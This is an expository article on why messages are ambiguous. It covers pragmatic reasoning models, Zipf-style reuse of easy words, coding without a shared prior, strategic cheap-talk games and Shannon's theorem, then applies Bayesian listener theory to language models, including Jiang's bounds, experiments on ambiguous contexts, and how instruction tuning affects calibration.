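Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, apply the model to the words "some" and "all". Suppose a speaker knows whether all the students passed a test or only some did, and both cases are equally likely. "Some students passed" is literally true in both. But at α = 1, a speaker who knows that all passed says "some" only a third of the time, so a listener who hears "some" can conclude with probability 0.75 that not all passed.

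The basic model fails when two expressions have the same literal meaning. "She stopped the car" and "She got the car to stop" describe the same result, but the longer version suggests something unusual, perhaps that she used the handbrake. In the model, speakers use the longer version less often by the same factor, exp(−α × extra effort), whatever they mean. By Bayes' rule, the listener therefore reaches the same posterior beliefs about the speaker's meaning from either sentence.

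Bergen and colleagues solve this by making speaker and listener unsure about literal meanings. The listener then infers the meaning of the expression and the speaker's intention together, and longer expressions come to stand for less common situations. "Some or all of the students passed" is literally true in the same cases as "Some of the students passed". To handle such sentences, the model must also apply the uncertainty to individual words and take account of how they combine.

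#### When effort makes ambiguity rational

Frank and Goodman assumed that all their words took the same effort. When words differ in effort, even a perfectly rational speaker can leave a message ambiguous. Suppose "circle" takes one unit more effort than the other words. For a speaker who means the blue circle, "circle" is more informative than "blue" by only ln 2, or 0.69 units, so "blue" is now the better choice. As α grows, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" almost every time, while one who means the blue square still says it half the time. The posterior probability of the circle given "blue" approaches 2/3, and the ambiguity of "blue" approaches 1/3 rather than zero.

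### Reusing short, easy words

In 1949, the linguist George Kingsley Zipf explained ambiguity in terms of effort. Speakers would work least if a single syllable, such as "ba", could express everything, while listeners would work least if every meaning had its own word. Zipf thought languages settle between these extremes. Wasow, Perfors and Beaver later objected that "ba" would save speakers little work, because they would constantly have to explain what they meant.

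In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) defend Zipf's conclusion with two arguments that do not rely on this conflict.

One argument is that messages need not repeat what the context already shows. Suppose an airport has a sales desk, where travellers want either a list of flights or a ticket, and a service desk, where they want either to cancel a ticket or to complain. If all four intentions are equally common, identifying one takes two bits. The choice of desk supplies one bit, so a traveller can say "one" or "two" to choose between the two services on the sign. At the desk, each message has an ambiguity of zero. For someone who reads a transcript without knowing the desk, each message has two equally likely intentions, so its ambiguity is 0.5.

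If a context c gives any information about the intention, H(θ|c) is less than H(θ). An efficient language conveys only H(θ|c) bits, which is too few to remove all the uncertainty for someone who doesn't know the context. Piantadosi and colleagues' conclusion is therefore about ambiguity out of context. A language can meet their standard of efficiency and still be completely unambiguous to the people using it, so their argument cannot explain why a clerk who knows the context is left in doubt.

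The other argument is that ambiguity lets speakers reuse easy words. If one meaning has an easy word, another has a hard one, and the two rarely occur in the same context, speakers can use the easy word for both. This saves effort whenever they express the second meaning, and listeners can infer from context which one they intend. "Run", for example, can refer to a tear in a pair of tights and to a score in baseball with little risk of confusion. The military alphabet instead sacrifices ease for clarity, since "Alpha" and "Bravo" take longer to say than "A" and "B" but are easier to tell apart over a bad radio connection.

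This argument works only if listeners can use context with little effort. Piantadosi and colleagues quote the linguist Stephen Levinson's view that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive", and they regard misunderstandings as rare enough to ignore.

#### Tests in English, German and Dutch

If languages reuse their easiest forms, those forms should have the most meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this with three measures of ease: how short a form is, how often people use it, and how typical its sounds are of the language. They used statistical models to estimate the effect of each measure while holding the others constant.

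They first counted homophones, which are different words with the same pronunciation, such as "we" and "wee". They also counted the noun and the verb "experiment" as different words. Their dictionary data covered 65,417 pronunciations in English, 310,668 in German and 277,522 in Dutch, with an average of 1.18, 1.03 and 1.05 words per pronunciation. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent pronunciations had more meanings. Pronunciations with more typical sounds also had more meanings in German and Dutch. In English, the main analysis found a slight effect in the opposite direction, but it would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

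They then counted the related senses of English words, such as the senses of "run" in "run to the store" and "run your fingers through your hair". The 20,582 nouns had an average of 2.0 senses, the 3,175 verbs 3.3 and the 1,536 adjectives 2.5. All three measures had the predicted effect in each group.

The results for syllables were less consistent. Piantadosi and colleagues measured a syllable's ambiguity by the number of words it appeared in. Frequent syllables and those with typical sounds appeared in more words in every language, but in German longer syllables did too, contrary to the prediction. When they removed the overlap between length and frequency, the effect of length was as predicted in English, reversed in German and absent in Dutch. The three languages are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than three unrelated languages would.

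Frequency is the hardest measure to interpret, because a form with more meanings has more uses and should be more frequent for that reason alone. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that a form with k meanings would then be about k times as frequent as a form with one, but frequency rises faster than the number of meanings. They attribute the faster rise to frequent forms being easier to process.

#### Homophones by chance

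Piantadosi and colleagues ask what other theory could predict that ambiguity is concentrated in easy forms. Chance is one answer. A language with 20 consonants and 5 vowels has 100 possible consonant-vowel syllables and 10,000 possible pairs of them. If 100 meanings each receive a random one-syllable form, the language will have an average of about 50 pairs of homophones. If they receive random two-syllable forms, the average is half a pair. Short words would therefore have more meanings even if nothing favoured their reuse.

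In 2020 Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen tested this explanation by comparing real vocabularies with artificial ones they had generated with the same sound patterns and word lengths. The real vocabularies had fewer homophones, which suggests that languages to some extent avoid them rather than favour the reuse of word forms. In 2021 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues replied that a problem in the method made these results doubtful. After correcting it, they found no clear pressure for or against homophones.

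Piantadosi and colleagues' data therefore do not establish that efficiency caused the pattern they found, at least for word length and typical sounds. Random collisions alone would not explain the effect of frequency. The argument about context is also unaffected, because it makes no prediction about which words should be ambiguous. Piantadosi and colleagues concede that they do not know how to test it.

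Piantadosi and colleagues present their results as evidence against Noam Chomsky's claim that language is not designed for communication. In *Language is only used for communication*, the linguist Peter Svenonius objects that they misunderstood his claim, because by "language" Chomsky means a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. If so, statistics about English vocabulary would have little bearing on it.

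#### Whether speakers avoid ambiguity

Speakers seem to try less hard to prevent ambiguity than the rational speech act model implies. Piantadosi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers in which people named pictured objects. When the display contained a large and a small baseball bat, speakers usually avoided the plain word "bat" and said something like "small bat". When it contained a baseball bat and a flying bat, they were much less likely to add a distinguishing word.

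In the basic model, "bat" describes two objects in both displays, so a literal listener assigns each object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who anticipates the listener should therefore be equally careful in both. One possible explanation is that speakers notice two objects of the same kind more readily than two meanings of the same word. If so, some ambiguity occurs because speakers fail to notice it, rather than because they decide to save effort.

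### When speaker and listener expect different things

Piantadosi and colleagues assume that speaker and listener have the same, or nearly the same, expectations about what people are likely to mean. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) study what happens when they do not.

If two people have exactly the same prior over intentions, a speaker can be very brief by saying a number n to express the nth most probable intention. But if they disagree even slightly about the order, the listener may misunderstand every message. A code that works despite such disagreements must include some redundancy, meaning more symbols than the speaker would need if the priors were the same.

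#### The code

Let p(θ) be the speaker's prior and p′(θ) the listener's. Juba and colleagues assume that the two never differ by more than a factor k, so that

p(θ) ≤ k p′(θ) and p′(θ) ≤ k p(θ) for every intention θ.

Speaker and listener share a dictionary that gives every intention one random string of zeros and ones of each length. Different intentions can have the same string, especially if it is short. The listener interprets a string as the most probable of its possible intentions according to p′. The speaker sends the shortest string for which the true intention θ satisfies

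p(θ) > k² p(θ′) for every other intention θ′ with the same string.

This margin is enough for the listener to decode every string correctly, because

p′(θ) ≥ p(θ)/k > k p(θ′) ≥ p′(θ′).

Suppose travellers at the airline's desk use this code, and the speaker's prior is again 0.6 for a list (L), 0.3 for buying (B) and 0.1 for cancelling (C). The dictionary is as follows:

| Intention | String of length 1 | String of length 2 |
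|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 00 |
| B | 0 | 01 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

If k is 1.2, then k² is 1.44. A speaker with intention L can send 0, because 0.6 is more than 1.44 × 0.3, or 0.432. A speaker with intention B has to send 01. If k is 1.5, then k² is 2.25, and a speaker with intention L has to send 00, because 0.6 is less than 2.25 × 0.3, or 0.675. The extra digit is necessary because the listener's prior could now be 0.40 for L, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C, in which case the listener would interpret 0 as B. Juba and colleagues compare a larger k to writing for a broader audience.

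#### The theorem

With a random dictionary, the average length of a message is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ k + 2,

where H(p) is the entropy of the speaker's prior in bits. To see why, consider which intentions could force the speaker to use a longer string. They must have a prior of at least p(θ)/k², and fewer than k²/p(θ) intentions can, because probabilities add up to 1. A random string of i digits matches a given rival's string with probability 2⁻ⁱ. The probability of any match is therefore at most the number of rivals times 2⁻ⁱ. Once i passes log₂(k²/p(θ)), this upper limit is below 1, and it halves with each further digit. The expected length for θ is therefore at most log₂(k²/p(θ)) + 2, and averaging over all intentions gives the bound.

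Doubling k adds at most two digits to this bound. Juba and colleagues also state that any code that works for all such pairs of priors has an average length of at least H(p) + log₂ k for some pair. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) examines how much extra length is necessary, both when listeners must always be right and when they may occasionally fail.

The code is ambiguous in that a string can mean different things in different contexts. Juba and colleagues show that avoiding this ambiguity can require much longer strings. If every string must have the same meaning in every context, then with a million possible intentions, at least one intention needs about 19 digits on average, even in a context where both people already know it is the right one. The ambiguous code needs at most four digits in that case if k is 2.

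Within a single context, however, the code is unambiguous. Two intentions that share a string cannot each have a prior more than k² times the other's, so the string can express at most one of them in any one context. As in Piantadosi and colleagues' argument, a message is ambiguous only to someone who does not know the context.

#### What the code leaves out

Juba and colleagues compare their code with the way mathematicians read the formula "log x/x". It could mean (log x)/x or log(x/x), but log(x/x) is always zero, and someone who meant zero would have written "0". In a refined version of the code, the listener likewise rules out any intention that has a shorter string of its own. This resembles the rational speech act model, where "blue" suggests the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

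The authors call their model unrealistic in many ways. The speaker has to choose a single k and be understood by every listener within that range. The code also counts all misunderstandings as equally serious, although some matter more than others. In "a tireless student and brilliant researcher", it hardly matters whether "tireless" also applies to the research. But a listener who misunderstands "you would be lucky to get him to work for you" could mistake a warning for a recommendation.

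Real speakers may also misjudge how much their listeners' expectations differ from their own. If the travellers in the example assume a k of 1.2 and the clerk's prior is 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the clerk will misunderstand every request for a list. In *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, Brochhagen considers people who talk repeatedly without sharing a prior. On this account, ambiguity is useful because it lets them adapt their language to each other and to the situation as they talk.

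### When speaker and listener want different things

All the accounts so far assume that the speaker wants the listener to identify the intention. But a salesperson may know exactly what a customer needs and still want them to buy something slightly more expensive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that even a small conflict of interest like this limits how precise a message can be. In their model, a sender knows a number θ, here what the customer needs, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action a. The message itself does not change the sender's payoff, and nobody can check whether it is true.

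In the standard example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver loses (a − θ)² and so wants a to equal θ. The sender loses (a − θ − b)² and so wants a to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would report θ + b instead of θ, so the receiver would stop taking the reports literally.

The most that the sender can credibly convey is a range. Suppose b is 0.1 and there are two messages, "low" for values below a threshold t and "high" for values above it. The receiver's best actions are the midpoints of the two ranges, t/2 and (1 + t)/2. A sender with θ = t must be indifferent between these actions, because otherwise senders just on one side of the threshold would switch messages. The sender's ideal action, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

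t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 0.3.

The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". No third message is possible. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a general equation for the thresholds, which implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. If the first range has length d, three ranges would have a total length of 3d + 1.2, which is more than 1 for any d.

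More generally, N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1:

| Bias b | Largest number of ranges | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

Vagueness hurts the sender as well. With a bias of 0.1, the sender's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the sender could make a binding promise to report θ exactly.

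In this model, a more precise message would take no more effort, so saving effort does not explain the receiver's uncertainty. If one divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal steps, each a separate intention, "low" leaves three equally probable intentions and "high" leaves seven. The average ambiguity is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a receiver who hears nothing. Further messages from the same sender would not help if they only described θ in other words, because the receiver would have the same reason to doubt them.

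*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such ranges exist, and the result still holds. But the theory does not predict which outcome people will reach. One outcome that is always possible is that the receiver ignores all messages and the sender, knowing this, says nothing useful.

#### People reveal more than the theory allows

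*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that in laboratory experiments, senders' messages contained more information about θ, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative outcome the theory allows. Average payoffs were still close to the predicted ones. Some people may dislike lying, which Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models by lowering the sender's payoff for false statements.

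A conflict of interest may also affect only some of what a speaker says. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products, knows how much each is worth to the buyer, and wants only to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe praise for both, but can believe a statement about which is better, because the seller doesn't care which the buyer chooses. Such a statement raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

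#### Noise can help

When speaker and listener have the same interests, noise can only make communication worse. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that noise can help when the speaker's and listener's interests differ. In the paper's example, b is again 0.1, and a random message replaces the one sent with probability 1/126. Three ranges are now possible, with thresholds at 0.04 and 0.32.

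Senders in the lowest range choose at random from almost all the available messages, while each of the other ranges has a single message of its own. Any random replacement therefore looks like a message from the lowest range. A receiver who gets such a message allows for a possible error and chooses 0.10 instead of the midpoint, 0.02. This is closer to what senders with a low θ want, so they have less reason to exaggerate. Even though some messages get lost, the receiver's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the sender's falls by the same amount.

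### Whether ambiguity is unavoidable

*Natural Languages as ε-Ambiguity Languages* claims that information theory makes some ambiguity unavoidable in any human language. It cites Shannon's coding theorem as support, but the theorem shows the opposite, since a sender transmitting below a channel's capacity can make the probability of error as small as desired.

In Shannon's example, a channel changes one binary digit in a hundred. If a sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate per digit falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. Transmitting each digit five times lowers it to about 0.00001. Repetition is slow, because it uses three or five digits to send one. The sender can make errors just as rare at any rate below the channel's capacity of about 0.92 bits per digit by encoding long blocks of digits together.

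Noise on this channel can turn any string into any other string of the same length, so the conclusion that the error rate ε is above zero is correct here. But ε can get arbitrarily close to zero, and on a channel without noise it can be exactly zero.

The post allows an exception for messages of "arbitrarily large complexity", and Shannon's method needs long blocks. People speak in short sentences and expect quick replies, so limits on length could leave some errors. The number of errors depends on the noise, the length of the messages and how much information they carry. It cannot be calculated from the coding theorem alone.

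#### Compression, variety and composition

The post also argues that language has to be ambiguous because it compresses intentions. Compression forces errors only if messages carry fewer bits than the intentions contain. The travellers' three intentions have an entropy of 1.30 bits. The prefix code {0, 10, 11} expresses them without ambiguity in an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 digits, which is close to that limit.

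Another premise, that speakers word the same intention in different ways, is true but does not make messages ambiguous, since synonyms can all point to one intention. Messages can still be ambiguous when speakers always choose the same words for the same intention. In Zipf's extreme case, everyone says "ba" whatever they mean, so the wording is completely predictable and listeners learn nothing from it.

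Finally, compositionality, which means building the meaning of a whole expression from the meanings of its parts, does not require ambiguity, although the post claims it does. The arithmetic expression "(2 + 3) × 4" gets its meaning from its parts and has only one reading. Juba and colleagues' code also shows that speakers would not have to specify every intention exhaustively without ambiguity, contrary to the post's concern, because its short strings rely mostly on context and the listener still decodes every one correctly.

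#### What would keep messages ambiguous

Even the wish to save effort does not always make messages ambiguous in context. Suppose the clerk responds to "Boston, please" by printing a list of flights, and all travellers know this. Travellers who want a list can safely use the short message. Those who want to buy a ticket or cancel would get the wrong service, so they should say what they want unless the extra words are more trouble than the mistake. If they all do this, "Boston, please" comes to mean only a request for a list, and its ambiguity is zero.

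The message stays ambiguous if some travellers don't know what the clerk will assume, choose their words carelessly, or don't mind being misunderstood at first. They probably won't mind when mistakes are easy to correct. A buyer who says "Boston, please" and receives a list only has to add "No, a ticket", and so has little reason to be explicit from the start.

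## A language model as the listener

Jiang uses Bayes' rule to argue that a language model can respond to intentions after learning only from text. A model that predicts text perfectly must respond to a message as if it had used the rule to infer the intentions behind it.

### From predicting text to weighing intentions

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or word fragment. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Because the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, this amounts to making the training text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. Jiang's argument builds on this in five steps:

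1. A large enough transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate any distribution of texts as closely as desired.
2. With unlimited training text, maximum likelihood estimation recovers the distribution that produced the text. The model's probability p(x) then equals the marginal probability q(x) for every message.
3. The probability that the model continues a prompt x with a reply y is therefore q(x, y)/q(x).
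4. In the two-step model, each text comes from a speaker with some intention, so this ratio is a sum over intentions: p(y|x) = Σ q(θ|x) q(y|x, θ).
5. If the prompt is unambiguous, one posterior is 1 and the others are 0. The sum reduces to q(y|x, θ₀), the distribution of replies suited to the one possible intention.

The fourth step describes the model's replies as a mixture, distributed as if someone had drawn an intention from the posterior and then written a reply to suit it. This does not show that the model represents intentions internally. As *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, any reply distribution fits the formula trivially if there is only one interpretation.

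Suppose the airline keeps a log in which each line contains a traveller's first message and the service they eventually received. A model that fits this log perfectly will continue "Boston, please" with "list" 60% of the time, "ticket" 37.5% and "cancellation" 2.5%. It will always continue "Sell me a ticket to Boston" with "ticket".

Even a model that fits perfectly is not necessarily the best possible listener. Sampling a reply from it means guessing each service with its posterior probability. After "Boston, please", this is right about 50% of the time, while always guessing a list is right 60% of the time. Choosing the model's most probable reply closes this gap in the log, where each service has one name, but can fail when replies are longer. If the 60% probability of a list were split equally among 100 wordings, each would have a probability of 0.006, and a single standard sentence about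 buying a ticket, with a probability of 0.375, would be the most probable reply.

### The bound for ambiguous prompts

For ambiguous prompts, Jiang's Proposition 2 limits how far the model's replies can depart from those suited to the dominant intention:

|p(y|x) − q(y|x, θ₀)| ≤ ε(x).

Jiao and colleagues prove the bound directly from the mixture. The dominant intention has a weight of 1 − ε, and all the others together have a weight of ε. Let r(y) be the average probability of the reply y under those other intentions, weighted by their posteriors. Then

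p(y|x) = (1 − ε) q(y|x, θ₀) + ε r(y),

and subtracting q(y|x, θ₀) from both sides gives

p(y|x) − q(y|x, θ₀) = ε [r(y) − q(y|x, θ₀)].

Both terms in the brackets are probabilities, so their difference is between −1 and 1, and the left-hand side is therefore between −ε and ε.

#### One reply and a whole set of replies

The bound is very weak when applied to a single reply, because any particular long reply is extremely improbable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of choices a model has for each token and finds values as low as 1.2 at the start of replies from tuned models. Even if the number stayed that low throughout, a typical reply of 100 tokens would have a probability of about one in 80 million. If ε is 0.01 and no reply has a probability above 0.01 under either distribution, the bound holds automatically, even for a model that answers every English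 prompt in French.

The same proof gives a much more useful result for sets of replies, such as all replies that list flights. One only has to replace the probability of y with the probability of the set, which is also between 0 and 1. The largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event is their total variation distance, so

TV(p(·|x), q(·|x, θ₀)) ≤ ε(x).

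If 98% of the replies suited to the dominant intention list flights and ε is 0.01, at least 97% of the model's replies must list flights. A model that answered in French would violate this form of the bound.

The exact distance is ε times the total variation distance between r and the replies suited to the dominant intention. This distance equals ε only if no reply suits both the dominant intention and one of the others. No reply in the airline's log does this, so the distance after "Boston, please" is ε, or 0.4. If the log instead recorded "passed to a colleague" for half of the travellers, regardless of what they wanted, the distance would fall to 0.2. If all travellers received the same reply, the distance would be zero, however ambiguous the message.

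The argument also works when the speaker's intention is not the dominant one, if we replace ε with 1 minus that intention's posterior probability. For a traveller who says "Boston, please" and wants to cancel, the limit is 0.975, which guarantees almost nothing.

#### Suitable does not mean true or helpful

The standard in Proposition 2 is the set of replies that follow the prompt in ordinary text when its writer has the dominant intention. These replies can be false. If people who ask a certain question usually get a popular misconception in reply, a perfect model will repeat it just as often. The standard replies can also be rude or useless, as many on the internet are.

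The standard also depends on what the writer of the reply knew. The airline's log records the service that each traveller eventually received, so it contains information about intentions beyond the first message. If it instead recorded the immediate response of a clerk who had heard only the message, that response would depend on the words alone, and q(y|x, θ) would be the same for every θ. The model would then imitate the clerk perfectly, including the clerk's misunderstandings, so the total variation distance would be zero.

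### Whether a perfect fit is realistic

Everything so far assumes that p equals q. Jiang acknowledges that this holds only in the limit of a sufficiently large model and unlimited text, and that the gap between p and q can be arbitrarily large for small models. In Jiang's account, abilities such as understanding prompts appear once scale makes the gap small enough.

How small the approximation error must be depends on the prompt. Jiang's definition of a good approximation requires p(x) to be within a small amount of q(x) for each message, but a reply's probability is the probability of the prompt and reply together divided by the probability of the prompt. If a prompt has a true probability of 10⁻¹² and the model is off by 10⁻¹⁰, the error is a hundred times the true probability. The model's probabilities for replies to that prompt could then be almost anything. Unlimited data removes the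 error, but with finite data, it is hardest to rule out for rare prompts.

Jiao and colleagues consider a perfect fit too strong an assumption and replace it with an error term. Let |V| be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, n the maximum length of a document, and N the number of training documents. For a one-layer transformer, they show that with high probability the error for a single token is at most of the order

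|V|^(n+2) / (Nn)^(1/4),

plus a smaller term. For a reply of r tokens, the error is at most r times as large. Adding ε(x) gives a version of Proposition 2 for models with imperfect training.

The theorem requires the network's width to be on the order of |V|^(n+1). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of context, this is 50,000¹⁰⁰¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷⁰³. Existing models have widths in the thousands or tens of thousands. The theorem also requires an unrealistic amount of training text. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the error formula is informative only when it gives a value below 1. Ignoring constant factors, this takes more than about 10¹⁸⁸³³ tokens. For comparison, the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms.

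Real models could still fit well despite these figures, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A width of |V|^(n+1) is large enough for the network to handle every possible text of 1,001 tokens separately, but language has regularities that could let it treat similar texts alike. The theorem therefore replaces the assumption of a perfect fit with conditions that no real model meets, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models come close to a perfect fit.

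A language model's next-token predictions need to be more accurate for longer replies, because their errors can add up. If the distribution of each next token is off by at most η in total variation distance, the distribution of a reply of r tokens is off by at most rη. Its distance from the distribution of replies suited to the dominant intention is then at most rη + ε(x), where ε(x) is the ambiguity of the message x. With an error of 0.001 per token, 200 tokens and an ambiguity of 0.05, this bound is 0.25, of which 0.2 comes from imperfect training.

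### Jiang's simulation

Jiang tested the theory on the artificial languages, whose true probabilities are known. These languages have six intentions arranged in a circle. After each message, the intention has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 50% chance of moving to the next one in the circle. Each message consists of 20 letters from a to r, plus a newline.

In the unambiguous language, each intention has its own three letters, such as a, b and c for the first, so a single letter identifies the intention. For the ambiguous languages, Jiang added a small probability of jumping to letters that belong to other intentions. Two of these languages are labeled ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.11. Jiang does not explain how these values relate to the ambiguity of individual messages, which must vary, since a message with letters from many intentions is harder to assign than one that uses only the three letters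 of its own intention.

Jiang trained a three-layer transformer with about 21 million parameters on these languages, and its distribution quickly approached the true one as the amount of training text grew. Under Jiao and colleagues' theorem, a model with a vocabulary of 19 symbols and a context of 32 symbols, the shortest Jiang used, would need a width of about 10⁴². Jiang's model came close to the true distribution with a far smaller width, presumably because the languages follow simple rules.

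To test Proposition 2, Jiang prompted the model with unfinished messages and used relative entropy to compare its continuations with the true distribution for the intention behind each prompt. The average divergence was small for the unambiguous language and rose slightly with ambiguity. Jiang shows the results in a graph without stating their values.

The direction of the effect agrees with the theory. With a perfect fit, the relative entropy of the suited replies with respect to the model's replies is at most −ln(1 − ε) nats, which is 0.06 nats for an ambiguity of 0.06 and 0.12 nats for an ambiguity of 0.11. But Jiang's measurement doesn't distinguish error that arises because the prompt leaves several intentions open, which no listener can avoid, from error that arises because the model weighs those intentions incorrectly. Separating the two requires comparing the model with an ideal listener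 who sees the same prompt and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

### Models are least accurate when the context is ambiguous

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*. Their data came from 12,288 hidden Markov models, each with 20 hidden states and 50 visible symbols. The models are combinations of shared building blocks. Each sequence has 200 symbols generated by one model, and the choice of model plays the role of the speaker's intention. Early in a sequence, many models could have produced the symbols, but by the end the source is clear.

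The researchers trained transformers with 1.1, 2.0, 6.3 and 25 million parameters and kept 1,000 of the hidden Markov models for testing. At each position in a sequence, they measured the divergence between the transformer's prediction for the next symbol and the ideal Bayesian prediction.

The transformers matched the ideal almost perfectly at the start, probably because they had memorised how common each symbol is. Their divergence from the ideal rose sharply after a few symbols, then declined steadily as the context grew. Larger transformers quickly became accurate in long contexts, but the rise in short ones persisted at all four sizes. Training on sequences of random length, which gave short contexts more weight, brought no significant improvement.

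Gagnon and colleagues suspect that a transformer does too little computation when many sources are possible, since it does about the same amount for every token. To address this, they applied the mixture formula directly. One network draws several guesses about the source, a second predicts the next symbol for each guess, and the system averages the predictions. With five guesses, the transformer with 1.1 million parameters did about as well as the ordinary one with 6.3 million, although the 1.1 million excludes the network that makes the guesses. For the largest transformer, the method made predictions worse with any number of guesses tried.

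The extended version of Proposition 2 adds a training error to the ambiguity of the prompt. Jiao and colleagues' error term is the same for every prompt, but in Gagnon and colleagues' experiment, the training error was largest in ambiguous contexts, where the ambiguity term is also large.

Not every hidden variable causes this difficulty. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 transformers, each with two layers and one attention head per layer. They were highly accurate at predicting variables that share a hidden cause, even in arrangements left out of training. Their sequences involved just three contexts, compared with 12,288 possible sources in the other experiment.

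#### Many possible next tokens

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) reports a related problem. Ambiguity here means that many tokens could come next, whatever the reason. A clear request can be ambiguous in this sense if the reply could begin in many ways, and a prompt with several possible intentions often will be too.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector of h numbers into probabilities for the next token. If k tokens are equally likely after each context, the number of contexts that this layer can store is proportional to 1/k. To represent every possible choice of k tokens exactly, h must be at least 2k, so a vector of 4,096 numbers suffices for up to 2,048 equally likely tokens. Early in training, the model learns a distribution over k equally likely tokens at a rate proportional to 1/k, because each token appears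 less often when k is larger.

To check these predictions, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of artificial text, in which each word depended only on the two words before it. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model made larger errors on those with more possible next words. It also consistently gave some probability to words that could never follow.

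Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so the researchers used OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters as a stand-in and compared the 1-billion-parameter version with it. The two differed more where more tokens were plausible according to the larger model. This is weaker evidence, since the larger model is far from the true distribution. The researchers conclude that scale reduces the problem but removes it only in the limit, which is also the only case where Jiang's equality holds exactly.

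### Instruction tuning as a change of reply intention

A model that only imitates text may continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To explain how developers turn such a model into an assistant, Jiang gives the reply an intention of its own. For an unambiguous prompt with intention θₓ,

p(y|x) = Σ q(θ|θₓ) q(y|θ),

where θ is now the intention behind the reply. The transition probability q(θ|θₓ) describes how often a reply with intention θ follows a prompt with intention θₓ. For ambiguous prompts, Jiang says that the formula holds to within ε(x).

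Suppose "How do I cancel my ticket?" leads to an answer with probability 0.5, to another question with probability 0.4 and to an insult with probability 0.1. In Jiang's account, instruction tuning should raise the probability of an answer and lower the other two, without changing how answers are worded, q(y|θ). People label replies as good or bad, and reinforcement learning then makes the bad ones less likely. Since these transition probabilities depend on the prompt's intention and not its wording, a correction for one prompt carries over to others with the same intention. Jiang uses this to explain why tuning is so effective.

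One finding in *LLM Probability Concentration* fits this account. Tuning typically reduced the effective number of choices per token by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the beginning of a reply. But the number also dropped rapidly when an untuned model was given a few opening words in the style of a tuned one. The untuned model could evidently already write in this narrower way, so much of the effect of tuning may come from changing how a reply starts. The finding does not show that the wording for each intention stays the same.

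Jiang concedes that nobody knows how to adjust only the transition probabilities, because the intentions are unknown. The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows what it would take. A common method maximises a reward R(y) while penalising departures from the original model, and its ideal result is a new distribution proportional to

p(y|x) exp(R(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If every reply reveals its intention and all replies with the same intention earn the same reward, only the transition probabilities change. For example, a reward that multiplies the weight of answers by 20 would turn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 into about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. In practice, people also prefer some answers to others for their accuracy, tone or length. The method then changes the wording as well.

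### Why tuned models no longer approximate the distribution of text

Either way, the tuned model's probabilities no longer match those of the training text. Reinforcement learning favours replies that earn a high reward, whether or not people often write them. Step 2 of Jiang's argument therefore applies to the model before this training, but most people use models that have had it.

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from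 four families. Untuned models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models tuned by reinforcement learning were not.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the training objective. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could predict text better by lowering the probability of its preferred answers in such cases. Training should produce an improvement this simple, provided the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among meanings. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, which removes this pressure toward calibration.

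Calibration is a weaker property than a perfect fit, and these tests concern facts rather than intentions. But they show that an untuned model can assign accurate probabilities to the meanings of whole answers, as the mixture formula requires.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares tuned and untuned versions of six models. Tuning and the chat format together increased calibration error by 15.8%. Most of the increase came from tuning, which also made the models more accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks that give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so that guessing can't score lower than admitting uncertainty.

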